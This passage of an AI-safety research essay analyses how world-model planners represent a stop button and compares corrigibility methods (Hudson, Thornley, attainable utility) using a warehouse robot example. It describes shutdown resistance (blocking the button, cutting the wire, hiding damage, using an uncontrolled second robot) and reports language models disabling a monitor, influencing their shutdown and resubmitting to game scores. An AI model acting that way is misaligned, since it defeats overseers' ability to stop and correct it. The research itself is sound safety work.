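The simplest way to keep a readout valid is to freeze the encoder, as V-JEPA 2 does. The same image then always gives the same reading, though the predictor can still change and produce different readings for planned states. A frozen encoder also can't learn to represent anything it missed.

If the encoder has to keep learning, the engineer can freeze the readout $g$ instead and penalize the encoder whenever $g$ gives the wrong answer:

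$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{model}}+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(g(h(x))-b)^2\big].$$

Yan and colleagues' grounding experiments suggest that such a term can work, but they trained the readout and the encoder together and did not keep the readout fixed through later updates. The method needs labelled presses in every round of training, including presses with the new gloves. Otherwise, the penalty applies only to scenes like the old ones.

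Keeping a representation stable may also make the model worse at learning. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trained image networks on a sequence of tasks. The networks could maintain their performance on an early task while their internal code for it changed. One method, elastic weight consolidation, kept the code stable but learned later tasks poorly. When the study added an anchor to a method that replays old examples, runs with less drift also learned new tasks less accurately. Fixing one variable should impair learning less than anchoring a whole representation, but none of these studies measures how much it does.

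A rising penalty on held-out presses would show that the readout is becoming less accurate, but not that the dynamics model had stopped using the fixed coordinate and started predicting from another copy of the button's state. To check for that, the engineer would have to change the coordinate and see whether the predicted motor power changes. She would also have to revise the definition when the equipment changes, since even a perfectly preserved readout of the wired button would miss stop orders from a wireless remote.

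### Choosing concepts that last

The engineer could instead write objectives only about variables that she expects every version of the model to represent similarly. She would need measurements across several seeds and updates to choose them. The natural latents theorem gives some reason to favour facts that many observations reveal, but it concerns whether a translation exists, so it doesn't establish that a direction stays fixed as the model learns.

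The measurements so far offer little basis for choosing concepts by their stability. In *Capsule Lens*, the 20 most stable concepts had a total drift of up to about 0.027 over five layers, compared with about 0.041 for the concepts that drifted most. The velocity results suggest that basic physical quantities stay readable, but a shutdown rule has to refer to the button and the wire whether or not those concepts are stable. Choosing by stability also gives no warning when a supposedly stable concept drifts, so the engineer would still have to test the old readout on fresh labels after each update.

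## Can alignment methods do without identification?

Fitting and retesting a readout after every update is a lot of work, so engineers would prefer an alignment method that never needs one. Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher, asked his colleagues what their proposals do about this in a post called *How are you dealing with ontology identification*. A model of human values assigns numbers to states as people describe them, whereas a planner needs numbers for states as its own model represents them. A translation $\tau$ from the planner's description to the human one connects the two:

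$$U_{\text{AI}}=U_{\text{human}}\circ\tau.$$

Jenner argues that proposals of this kind contain a $\tau$ even when nobody writes one down. If people rate videos of a robot and a network learns to predict the ratings, the implicit $\tau$ is the human simulator from the vault example, so the robot learns to produce results that look good on video. Jenner allows that a clever proposal might avoid the problem.

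### Replies to Jenner

One commenter compared ontology identification to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning algorithm is better than all others on every possible kind of data. Engineers can mostly ignore these theorems because real data has enough structure for learning to work. The commenter suggested that ordinary training might similarly produce the right translation by default. Jenner agreed that it could, but thought it very risky to rely on. He replied that researchers have seen many cases of good generalization, but no comparable evidence that identification is easy in practice.

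Some evidence of this kind exists for language models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticizes a theorem that assumes an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one. Thorstad replies that leading AI systems learn what theft is, and may extend what they learn about shutdown requests to new situations in the same way. That is plausible for a model trained on many descriptions of theft, but a warehouse robot trained on video and motor commands has no such descriptions to learn from.

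Another commenter pointed out that a good enough model of human error would also solve the problem. Suppose a fake camera picture leads the supervisor to approve a bad plan. We could say that she values the picture, or that she values the real parcels and misjudges them when the picture is fake. On the second account, her errors include everything she doesn't know, so a model of her errors contains the translation. The commenter admitted that this is true only in a trivial sense. Jenner replied that anyone with a way to get the translation should use it directly to elicit latent knowledge, without modeling human error.

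A third suggestion was to train a simulation of humans and let the simulated people solve the problem, but someone would still have to check that the simulation really was of people. Jenner also expects that some research agendas will have to solve identification in a hidden form, and that work that simply assumes a translation is very unlikely to produce one.

### Values in whose ontology?

The designer of a robot that learns values by watching people has to choose the ontology in which to express those values. Suppose the supervisor presses the stop button, unaware that the wire is cut, and walks under a raised parcel. If the robot assumes that she shares its ontology, which includes the wire, it must conclude either that she wants to stand under a moving load or that she has made a mistake. To recognize the mistake reliably, it needs a model of what she knows, and that model must include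 her ontology.

The robot could instead learn her values in her ontology. Those values would explain her behavior, but the robot would need a translation between the two ontologies before it could plan with its own model. The translation has to be right almost everywhere, because a planner may head for the one bad state that the translation maps to a good one. A third option is to plan with her model of the world as well as her values. This needs no translation, but the robot would share her blind spots and predict that the button works whatever has happened to the wire.

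So identification is hard to avoid if a robot has to learn human values in general. Corrigibility is a more promising case, and one commenter guessed that Jenner's argument applies to it much less. Designers only have to make the robot accept a stop signal that they built themselves, rather than describe what people value.

### Costs learned from human judgement

The cost function in a planner like LeCun's could be a trained network, as in the vault example. The supervisor scores pictures of predicted states, and the network $c(z)$ learns to predict her scores from the latent states. Nobody has to work out how the 192 numbers encode the button, because training fits a function of them to the scores.

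If two predicted futures differ only in the wire's condition, the supervisor sees identical pictures and gives them the same score, so $c$ learns to ignore the wire even if the latent state represents it perfectly. The engineer could instead use recorded episodes that end with a press, so that the supervisor sees whether the robot stops before she scores the episode. Identification is then part of designing the training data, because someone has to know that the wire matters and arrange a test that reveals its condition.

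Those tests also have to be frequent. Suppose the supervisor deducts 10 points when the robot ignores a press, but only one episode in a hundred ends with a press. A network trained on squared error learns the average score, so it deducts only 0.1 points for a cut wire. If a parcel is worth one point, that penalty just cancels the 0.1 points the robot gains from its shortcut through the cable duct.

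In 2023, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected that nobody knows how to write a built-in cost that would make the agent in LeCun's proposal care about people. If the cost were instead learned from human scores, the planner would favor plans that fool the supervisor, as in the vault.

### Goals given as images

A goal picture needs no labels, but as with the ten parcels and the unpressed button, it specifies everything it shows. An engineer who doesn't want the robot to care about the button's position can supply one picture with the button up and another with it down, and measure the distance to the nearer one:

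$$C(z)=\min_j\|z-z_j\|^2 .$$

Each additional two-valued fact that shouldn't matter doubles the number of pictures needed, so ten such facts require 1,024. The choice of pictures now depends on human concepts, because the engineer has to know which facts to vary.

Even with all these goal images, the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button, because if it stops early, it never reaches a scene with ten stacked parcels. An image also can't show a wire behind a panel. Goal images can remove the need to locate variables for the task, but they don't make the robot accept shutdown.

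### Penalizing changes in ability

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed around 2020, penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. These can be goals that nobody cares about. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect under such a goal after action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

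$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big| .$$

In large worlds based on the Game of Life, Turner and colleagues also tested a version with one random goal defined on the output of a learned encoder. The agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects, and nobody had to label any part of the encoding.

In the warehouse, suppose a random goal is worth 100 if the robot keeps running and 0 if it stops, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. The robot can attain a value of 50 if it does nothing and 100 if it cuts the wire. With $\lambda=0.2$, the penalty is 10, which is more than the robot gains by cutting the wire.

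This removes the need to locate the wire, but the latent state must still represent it. If the model merges the cut wire with the intact one, $Q_i$ is the same for both and the penalty is zero. The penalty also discourages useful repairs, since mending a cut wire lowers the attainable value from 100 to 50 and the robot loses the same 10 points.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, begins by giving the agent a way to refuse. Each action has two versions. One refuses any stop signal or other update that arrives through a designated channel ($a_0$), and the other accepts it ($a_1$). An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend anything on blocking the signal. Hudson then rewards both versions according to the value the agent would expect if it refused, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

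$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\,\mathbb 1[i=1].$$

The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing from protecting its goal for later.

If the robot can refuse, working normally is worth 10 parcels. Parking a pallet in front of the button takes time and reduces that to 9.5. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting, working normally and accepting scores 10.1, more than any other combination of the two choices. The robot therefore leaves the button alone and stops when someone presses it. Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible if the goal places no value on its own preservation. The transformation does not reduce performance before someone sends an update, provided an action has the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has.

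This method comes closest, of those in this section, to removing the need for identification. The stop signal arrives in a register that the engineers control, and the robot chooses its work as if the signal had no effect. The latent state could still give the right values even if it did not represent the button at all.

The robot does need accurate predictions of what happens when it refuses. Hudson suggests making the accepting action work only some of the time during training, so that the agent sees both outcomes. In a warehouse, the robot would have to ignore some real button presses. As with Holtman's design, the engineers would also have to route the button through software.

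The model must also predict that the robot loses nothing by refusing. If it predicts that an operator whose press has no effect will switch off the mains, working normally is again worth only 5 parcels, and the robot does better to hide the damaged shelf from her. The engineers could make the mains switch a designated channel too, but they would have to list every other way people might stop the robot and do the same for each. That list would still be much shorter than a list of all the ways to interfere with a signal.

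In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent in a gridworld had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile was a designated shutdown channel. The agent was supposed to disable the other tile and accept shutdown from the designated one. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, and no other agent did so in more than 10%. When only the designated tile was active, an agent that could not refuse shutdown learned to disable that tile in 80% of runs. All the agents received a map and a record of which tiles were off, so the experiment doesn't test a model that has to learn this information from images.

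Hudson also gave the transformed goal to three language models as a prompt. The models could pass a set of coding tests only by cheating, and they would be shut down if a monitor caught them planning to cheat. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases. With the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%. A prompt can have this effect because language models already have concepts of monitors and shutdown. A latent world model would have to learn them from its training data.

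### Preferences only between equal lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that don't care when they are shut down. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is the agent's whole life up to shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

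Thornley's reason for using length is close to the case against identification. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, an agent that manipulates the user into leaving it on is resisting shutdown, but an agent left on because the user is satisfied with it is not. Measuring length doesn't require this judgement, so Thornley expects it to be easier to train an agent to be neutral about length than to train it not to resist shutdown.

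Together with some other conditions, the proposal implies that the agent ranks plans by

$$\sum_{l} u(X\mid l),$$

where $u(X\mid l)$ is the utility of plan $X$ if shutdown comes at time $l$. The sum leaves out the probability of each shutdown time, so the agent acts as if it could not affect when it is shut down.

To train such agents, developers have each one play several rounds in the same environment without remembering earlier rounds. In round $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

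$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant below 1, $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect at this length. Suppose $\lambda=0.9$, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the longer one multiplies its reward by 0.9 and the shorter one by 1.11. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

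Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with simple agents in a single gridworld. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on hundreds of gridworlds and tested them on new ones. They used two training algorithms, whose agents scored 11% and 18% higher than ordinary agents on usefulness, the share of available coins they collected given the length they chose. The agents' input had separate channels for the time left until shutdown and for a button that delays it, so in effect they received the relevant state variables with labels.

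A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a harder test for two 8-billion-parameter language models. In one prompt, the model has to write a speech, which scores 4 if shutdown comes early (a 60% chance) and 9 if it comes late (a 40% chance). The model can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers both scores by 1. Making this effort raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the sum of the two scores, which a neutral agent maximizes, from 13 to 11.

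| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 23% | 0% |

A model that chose at random according to these probabilities would still give something up to influence its shutdown in about a quarter of cases, which is far from neutral. But a model that always chose its most likely option would almost never do so. The prompts give every shutdown time and probability in words, so the models don't have to infer them.

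For the warehouse robot, Thornley's proposal requires identifying only one variable, the time of shutdown. Labels for that variable come from a log of motor power, so training needs no labels for the wire. A planner would still have to predict how well each plan turns out for each shutdown time.

The engineer again relies on human concepts when deciding what counts as a shutdown. Suppose a flat battery counts, and the robot has a 10% chance of running until evening, or 90% if it stops to recharge. Without recharging, it stacks 5 parcels by noon and 15 by evening. Recharging reduces either total by one parcel. The robot would stack 13 parcels on average if it recharged and 6 if it didn't, but the neutral robot compares $4+14=18$ with $5+15=20$ and doesn't recharge. Thorstad makes the general objection that longer trajectories are often better, and that an agent that is neutral between lengths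 can lose any amount of performance by ignoring this. The engineer could exclude flat batteries, but the definition of length would then have to distinguish stops that people order from all others.

Hudson objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose someone has pressed the shutdown button, and the robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of continuing to run. Setting its parcel down safely is worth 1 if the robot shuts down and 10 if it keeps running. Driving on to the next pallet is worth 0 if it shuts down and 12 if it keeps running. The neutral robot adds the values for each option, gets 11 for setting the parcel down and 12 for driving on, and drives on.

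### The warehouse plans scored three ways

The table gives each plan's score under the three methods for the robot that can expect 5 parcels from normal work because someone may press the button before it starts. Under each method, the robot picks the plan with the highest score in that column. The scores assume that hiding the shelf loses one parcel and leaves a one in nine chance of a press, that the robot could refuse a stop without any loss under Hudson's method, and that every plan leaves at least a tiny chance of an early shutdown under Thornley's. The table leaves out Hudson's bonus, which is the same for every plan.

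| Plan | Expected parcels | Ability penalty | Hudson | Thornley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a shortcut that happens to cut the wire | 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Block the button | 9.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Cut the wire on purpose | 9 | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Hide the damaged shelf | 8 | 0.2 | 9 | 9 |
| Pass the parcels to a second robot that the button doesn't stop | 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Work normally | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

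Under all three methods, the agent does better by working normally than by blocking the button, deliberately cutting the wire or hiding the shelf. This is an advantage over partial identification, because no engineer had to think of those plans or write a penalty for each one.

The robot with the ability penalty passes its parcels to the second robot because this doesn't change what it could achieve itself. Thornley's robot does the same, since the second robot stacks 7 parcels whether or not the first is shut down. Hudson's robot prefers to do the work itself, but only because the second robot is slower. If it could build a helper that added five parcels to its own ten, it would do so whether or not the helper obeyed the button. Hudson proposes penalizing every action that creates an agent without the same corrigibility. Someone has to specify which actions those are, and Hudson leaves a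 full definition to later work.

Hudson's robot also takes the shortcut and cuts its wire by accident. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may disable its own shutdown as a side effect, and points to work such as Turner's as a possible remedy. Adding the ability penalty to the robot's original goal would not be enough, because a robot that can refuse every stop has the same abilities with or without the wire, so the penalty for cutting it would be zero. The engineer would have to calculate the penalty as if the robot always obeyed. Normal work would then score 10, compared with 0.1 for the shortcut, and would beat every other plan in the table. Nobody would have to locate the wire, but the latent state would have to represent it, and the model would have to predict correctly what a press does when the wire is cut.

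## What is worth developing before planning agents become common?

How much early research on latent states is worth doing depends on whether companies will deploy agents that plan in those states and how much warning there will be. The companies with the clearest plans to build such agents are still doing basic research.

### How likely is a shift?

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. According to Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026), investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos put about $1 billion into the company in March 2026, valuing it at $3.5 billion before the investment. AMI expects its technology to be used first in factories and hospitals. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI had no product or research results at the time of the funding. Six months later, its co-founder Michael Rabbat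 told a conference panel that it was still in a research phase. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that he later ruled out announcing products or schedules for now.

Larger companies are also building world models. Mint's *Bots in the real world* reported new ones from Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent within two weeks in spring 2026, and noted that Google DeepMind makes both the chatbot Gemini and the world model Genie 3. Meta, where LeCun's colleagues built V-JEPA 2, may now be less committed to world models. LeCun left after disagreeing with Mark Zuckerberg about the future of AI, while Meta was reorganizing its AI work under Alexandr Wang.

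Counting "world models" overstates the shift, though. The best-developed product from World Labs, which raised $1 billion in February 2026, generates virtual environments for people to explore, and these don't choose actions. In AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the company's founder, Fei-Fei Li, calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that within six months every company would use the label to raise money. Finding a stop button in a planner's latent state is a problem only for the narrower class LeCun has in mind, models that let an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

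The case that language models won't suffice is strongest for physical work. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that picking up a mug involves geometry, motion and contact, which he considers much more complex than predicting the next word. LeCun goes further and calls language models a dead end, a view he repeated at a conference in July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). One founder told AP that fundamental research on language models is over and only applications remain. That is hard to reconcile with *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents built on a language model designed and ran alignment experiments for days at a time. Investors also disagree with the founder. AP puts their commitments to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the trillions of dollars,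 about a thousand times what AMI has raised.

Language models may also come to include world models as components. In December 2025, LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a vision-language model with 1.6 billion parameters. LeMagIT reports that it matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images with almost a third of the decoding operations. In a warehouse, a language model could take an instruction such as "stack these by door 3" and pass it to a planner that works in a latent state. The instruction would then have to be translated into a cost function over the 192 numbers in that state. Developers would make this translation work for doors and parcels because the robot needs it to do its job, but they would have less reason to check that it also works for "don't disable the stop button".

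A shift in robotics and industry therefore seems more likely than a general replacement of language models, and it will probably be gradual because factories replace their machines slowly. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described current models as brittle, even judging by preprints from LeCun's own circle. But outsiders could learn of a breakthrough late. Cadena 3 reports that the head of a company selling training data to world-model developers doesn't know what his customers are building. LeBrun has promised to release open-source code, which would help, though he hasn't promised to release everything.

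### Seven lines of research

Small open models make much of the research cheap enough to start now. LeWorldModel is small enough that a university group can vary the training data and train it again many times. The lines of research differ more in who is already pursuing them and in what they would be worth if language models stay dominant:

| Line of research | Who has worked on it or close to it | Value if language models stay dominant |
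|---|---|---|
| Test suites with known states and rare safety variables | Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider; Tan and colleagues; Mootz and colleagues | Low, apart from the methods of measurement |
| Identifiability of two-valued and interacting variables | Klindt and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues | Low, because the theorems concern particular training losses |
| Grounding named variables during training | Yan and colleagues | Low to moderate, since labels can shape a language model's internal state too |
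| Corrigibility theorems that allow for latent-state error | Nayebi; Hudson | Moderate, because language models also estimate values imperfectly |
| Tests of whether readouts survive retraining | *Capsule Lens* and other studies of language models | High, because developers keep updating language models |
| Natural latents in trained networks | Wentworth and Lorell | High if it succeeds, because the theory isn't tied to one design |
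| Elicitation from internal states | ARC; Anthropic | High |

Without a test suite, nobody can tell whether the other methods work on the variables that matter for shutdown. The existing simulations contain poles, cubes and hidden masses. A researcher could add a stop button and a wire to one of LeWorldModel's tasks, with presses in 1% of episodes and cut wires in 0.1%, and withhold some combinations from training. She would measure whether the wire's state can be read from the model, and whether the predicted effect of a press and the planner's choice depend on it. Testing five frequencies of presses, four of cut wires and five random seeds would take 100 training runs, or about 17 days on one processor at four hours per run. The suite would fail if the methods that did best in simulation did no better than others on recordings from real robots.

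A stop button breaks the assumptions of the LeJEPA theorem, but a short calculation suggests that the two-valued case may be less hopeless than it looks. The LeJEPA loss favors features that change slowly. Suppose the button is down 1% of the time and each press lasts 100 steps on average. The chance of release at each step is 0.01 and the chance of a new press is about 0.0001, so the correlation between successive values is

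$$1-0.01-0.0001\approx0.99.$$

An ordinary variable with $\rho=0.9$ scores lower, so the loss favors keeping the button, however rarely anyone presses it. The obstacle is the Gaussian constraint. Scaled to a variance of 1, the button's entry would be about −0.1 when it is up and 9.95 when it is down, which is far from a bell curve. VICReg, an older way of preventing collapse, constrains only the variances of the entries and the correlations between them. Klindt and colleagues have already compared it with LeJEPA and published their code, so someone could train both on a simulated world with a slow, rare button and see which one keeps it. If an encoder that merges the button's two positions can reach the same lowest loss as one that separates them, training alone can't guarantee that the encoder will separate them, and the designers will need labels.

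Separating the button from other variables afterwards is a different problem. Encouragingly, Zheng and colleagues' condition on footprints requires no assumption about how the variables are distributed. But they define a footprint by how an observation changes with an infinitesimal change in the variable, and a button can't move by an infinitesimal amount. A version for two-valued variables would have to compare whole images with the button up and down. For variables that influence one another, they point to existing guarantees that use interventions, but nearly all of these rely on reconstructing the observations or on an explicit probability model of them, and JEPAs have neither.

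Research on grounding mostly lacks a measure of how many labels it takes. The obvious experiment is to train LeWorldModel with 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled button presses, keep the head that reads the button, and test it on both real images and predicted states. The same labels could also train a small separate network, like the one Mootz and colleagues trained for their maze, which can be used on camera images but not on predicted states. Grounding would lose much of its appeal if the separate network did as well as the grounded head on images and the grounded head failed on predicted states.

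Corrigibility theorems need margins for error, and Hudson's method shows what these might look like. The warehouse robot values normal work at 10 parcels and blocking the button at 9.5. If each estimate can be wrong by up to $e$, the robot may block the button once $2e$ exceeds 0.5, which happens when $e$ is just over a quarter of a parcel. Errors matter much less when the robot chooses between accepting and refusing a stop signal. Both versions of the action use the same estimate of $Q_G(s,a_0)$, so an error in it cancels and the bonus for accepting determines the choice. A useful theorem would state a margin of this kind for each incentive. The theorem would still be true, but wouldn't help an engineer, if trained models had value errors many times larger than those margins.

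A retraining test could reproduce the orange gloves example. A researcher would train a small world model, fit a probe for the button, continue training the model on recordings with gloves, and test the old probe. They would then refit the probe with 5, 50 and 500 new labels. This would take days. If five labels always restored the readout, correcting for retraining would be routine maintenance rather than a research problem.

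Looking for natural latents inside networks is much more speculative. John Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* describes two approaches. One starts from physical systems and asks which summaries suit them, and the other starts from trained networks and asks which patterns they all learn to represent. He considers the second "much more wide open". A modest start would be to simulate two cameras that both see the stop button, search a trained latent state for functions that either recording alone determines, and check whether one of them represents the button. Finding different functions with different random seeds, or always finding the lighting, would count against the approach.

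The lamp and the wire provide a similar small test for elicitation. In a simulator, a researcher can use the lamp's state to label whether the wire is intact, train a reporter on those labels, and score it on plans that cut the wire but leave the lamp lit. She can repeat this with each penalty that Christiano and colleagues considered. If every reporter's answers tracked the lamp, she would have evidence that the penalties don't work even in an easy case. If a penalty led the reporter to track the wire, that would be weaker evidence that it works in general, because it may not have the same effect in a model that has learned how people reason.

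### Wentworth's shared bottleneck

Wentworth argues that some of this work is worth doing whichever kind of AI arrives. In *The Plan* (2023) he looks for robust bottlenecks, meaning subproblems that obstruct many different routes to alignment. Someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 couldn't have known which design would succeed, but nearly every design would have benefited from better ways to see electric fields and charge densities. A subproblem that obstructs every route he can think of will probably obstruct routes he hasn't thought of. He believes one such subproblem is understanding abstraction, or which structures in the world a learner will come to use as concepts.

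Wentworth's preferred route is to use interpretability to find a suitable goal among an AI's internal concepts, then redirect its planning toward that goal. This requires a translation between the AI's concepts and human ones that stays accurate under optimization pressure. A second route tries to work out what an agent is. A theory of programs that copy themselves, for instance, first has to define what counts as a copy. A third starts from philosophy, roughly 60–80% of which he thinks consists of finding precise versions of intuitive concepts.

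He also gives a reason to test rare situations in particular. Suppose a written objective $\hat U$ is never more than $\epsilon$ away from what people actually want, $U$. If the planner picks the plan $\hat x$ that is best by $\hat U$, and $x^*$ is truly best, then

$$U(\hat x)\ge\hat U(\hat x)-\epsilon\ge\hat U(x^*)-\epsilon\ge U(x^*)-2\epsilon.$$

If the readout is off by at most 0.1 parcels everywhere, the planner loses at most 0.2 parcels. An approximate readout is therefore fine if its error is small everywhere. It is dangerous if it fails completely in some region, such as the few recordings with a cut wire.

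Wentworth lists corrigibility among the problems that would remain after the theory of abstraction he hopes for, and suggests that others could already be looking for a suitable goal structure in parallel. One commenter on *the plan 2022 update* (2022) instead took the argument to mean that solving abstraction would also solve corrigibility.

The argument is persuasive about translation between concepts, but it depends on which plans one thinks could work. In his 2025 update, Wentworth calls natural abstraction the bottleneck for plans that aren't doomed for some other reason, and he considers several plans that don't depend on abstraction doomed. Hudson's and Thornley's proposals involve far fewer human concepts than his preferred route, so someone who thinks they might work will see abstraction as less of a shared bottleneck. The argument also supports developing a general theory of abstraction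 more than it supports grounding a button in LeWorldModel. Wentworth warns researchers against deciding in advance that concepts correspond to neurons or directions, and an engineer who fits a linear probe assumes that they correspond to directions.

Early work on a bottleneck is also worthwhile only if people can make progress on it. A commenter on the 2025 update complains that natural latents lump together very different things, such as a particular object and the category "tree", and that the theory has advanced less than Wentworth's expectations implied. The commenter also doubts that concepts such as love and humor will be natural for a mind built differently from ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes the extreme case, in which no faithful translation of human concepts exists. In that case, starting early might reveal the problem sooner but would achieve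 nothing else.

### The case for waiting

Work done now may assume a design that planning agents won't use. A proof about LeJEPA's loss wouldn't apply to a planner trained by reconstruction or on rewards, and AMI hasn't disclosed what it will build. This is a serious objection to the identifiability research but a much weaker one to the test suite, because the suite can evaluate any model that encodes images and predicts the results of actions.

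Developers also fund part of this work already because it improves performance. LeCun co-wrote the identifiability theorem, and the cup-and-knife example from Zheng and colleagues is about precise control. One of Yan and colleagues' two grounding terms also improved planning. But while improving performance gives developers a reason to model cups and joint angles, it gives them little reason to add the term that made the robot's state readable or to collect examples of cut wires.

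It is uncertain whether world-model companies will pay for the rest. LeBrun says AMI will develop applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". But LeCun has "zero concerns" about recent incidents such as the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames leaky sandboxes and says the agents did what people had asked of them. Someone with that view would sensibly spend money on better containment and hardware stops, but would have less reason to study whether a planner's latent state contains the means of getting around them.

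The most interesting reason to wait is that AI systems may soon do the research themselves. Chen and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures of language models, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received scores on several benchmarks. In all ten cases, the model trained with the leading method beat the original on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

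The study also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On the seven failures they covered, the agents' best method outscored the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck.

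Small world models suit this kind of search fairly well. If one training run takes three hours, five agents could try 80 methods in 48 hours, varying the grounding loss, the mix of training data or the way of preventing collapse. There may therefore be little point in paying people to do the same search slowly in 2026.

But the agents had benchmarks to optimize against. Chen and colleagues give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of work that is hard to supervise, and they warn that automated alignment could go wrong through unknown or rare failures, for which no benchmark exists. A readout for a stop button currently belongs in that category. Building the test suite would turn part of the problem into the kind of work that agents handle well. That part includes the narrow version of elicitation with the lamp, because the simulator provides the true state of the wire.

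The suite should contain several environments and hold one back, because methods tuned on a single benchmark in the experiment didn't generalize. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in most of these an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A lucky score is more likely when there are few test cases. If a readout detects 80% of presses and the test contains ten, it scores 10 out of 10 about 11% of the time. Ten resubmissions, each tested on ten new presses, would give it a 68% chance of at least one perfect score. A simulator can supply thousands of presses, which removes most of this problem.

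In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and Buhl (2026) are more worried about tasks with no clear criterion of success. Training pushes an agent toward the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents that share weights and data may all make the same ones. A flawed proof that some readout is safe could therefore pass several automated reviews. Wentworth objects that people can't delegate research they don't understand. He compares them to a client who asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink.

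Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a researcher's idea as a starting point didn't improve the agents' results. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wentworth, because people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and much of the understanding he has in mind goes into that choice. Agents may not need advice on how to raise a score, while people still need to know whether the score measures what they care about.

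It therefore seems sensible to wait before searching for better training methods, but unwise to delay building the tests. Proofs fall in between. A proof assistant can check the logic, as it did for Klindt and colleagues, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions describe a warehouse. Wentworth would change strategy only with about 18 to 24 months left, the time he thinks it would take to assemble the best available approach.

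### An illustrative calculation

A rough formula shows how these considerations interact. Let $p$ be the chance that world-model planners become common, $T_w$ the chance that early results transfer to them, and $T_l$ the chance that the results transfer to language models if those stay dominant. Let $M$ be the months of later work that a person-year of early work saves if its results transfer. The expected saving is

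$$V=M\,[\,p\,T_w+(1-p)\,T_l\,].$$

The inputs below are illustrations rather than estimates, and someone else could reasonably choose very different ones. $M$ is low for identifiability because developers will probably do much of that work anyway.

| Line of research | $M$ | $T_w$ | $T_l$ | $V$ if $p=20\%$ | $V$ if $p=70\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation from internal states | 5 | 30% | 40% | 1.90 | 1.65 |
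| Retraining tests | 3 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Test suite | 6 | 60% | 10% | 1.20 | 2.70 |
| Natural latents in networks | 12 | 10% | 10% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Identifiability of two-valued variables | 4 | 30% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.90 |

If the chance of a shift, $p$, is 20%, the test suite saves an expected $6\times(0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1)=1.2$ months. Elicitation ranks first at that probability because it would also help with language models. At 40%, both save 1.8 months, and above that the test suite saves more.

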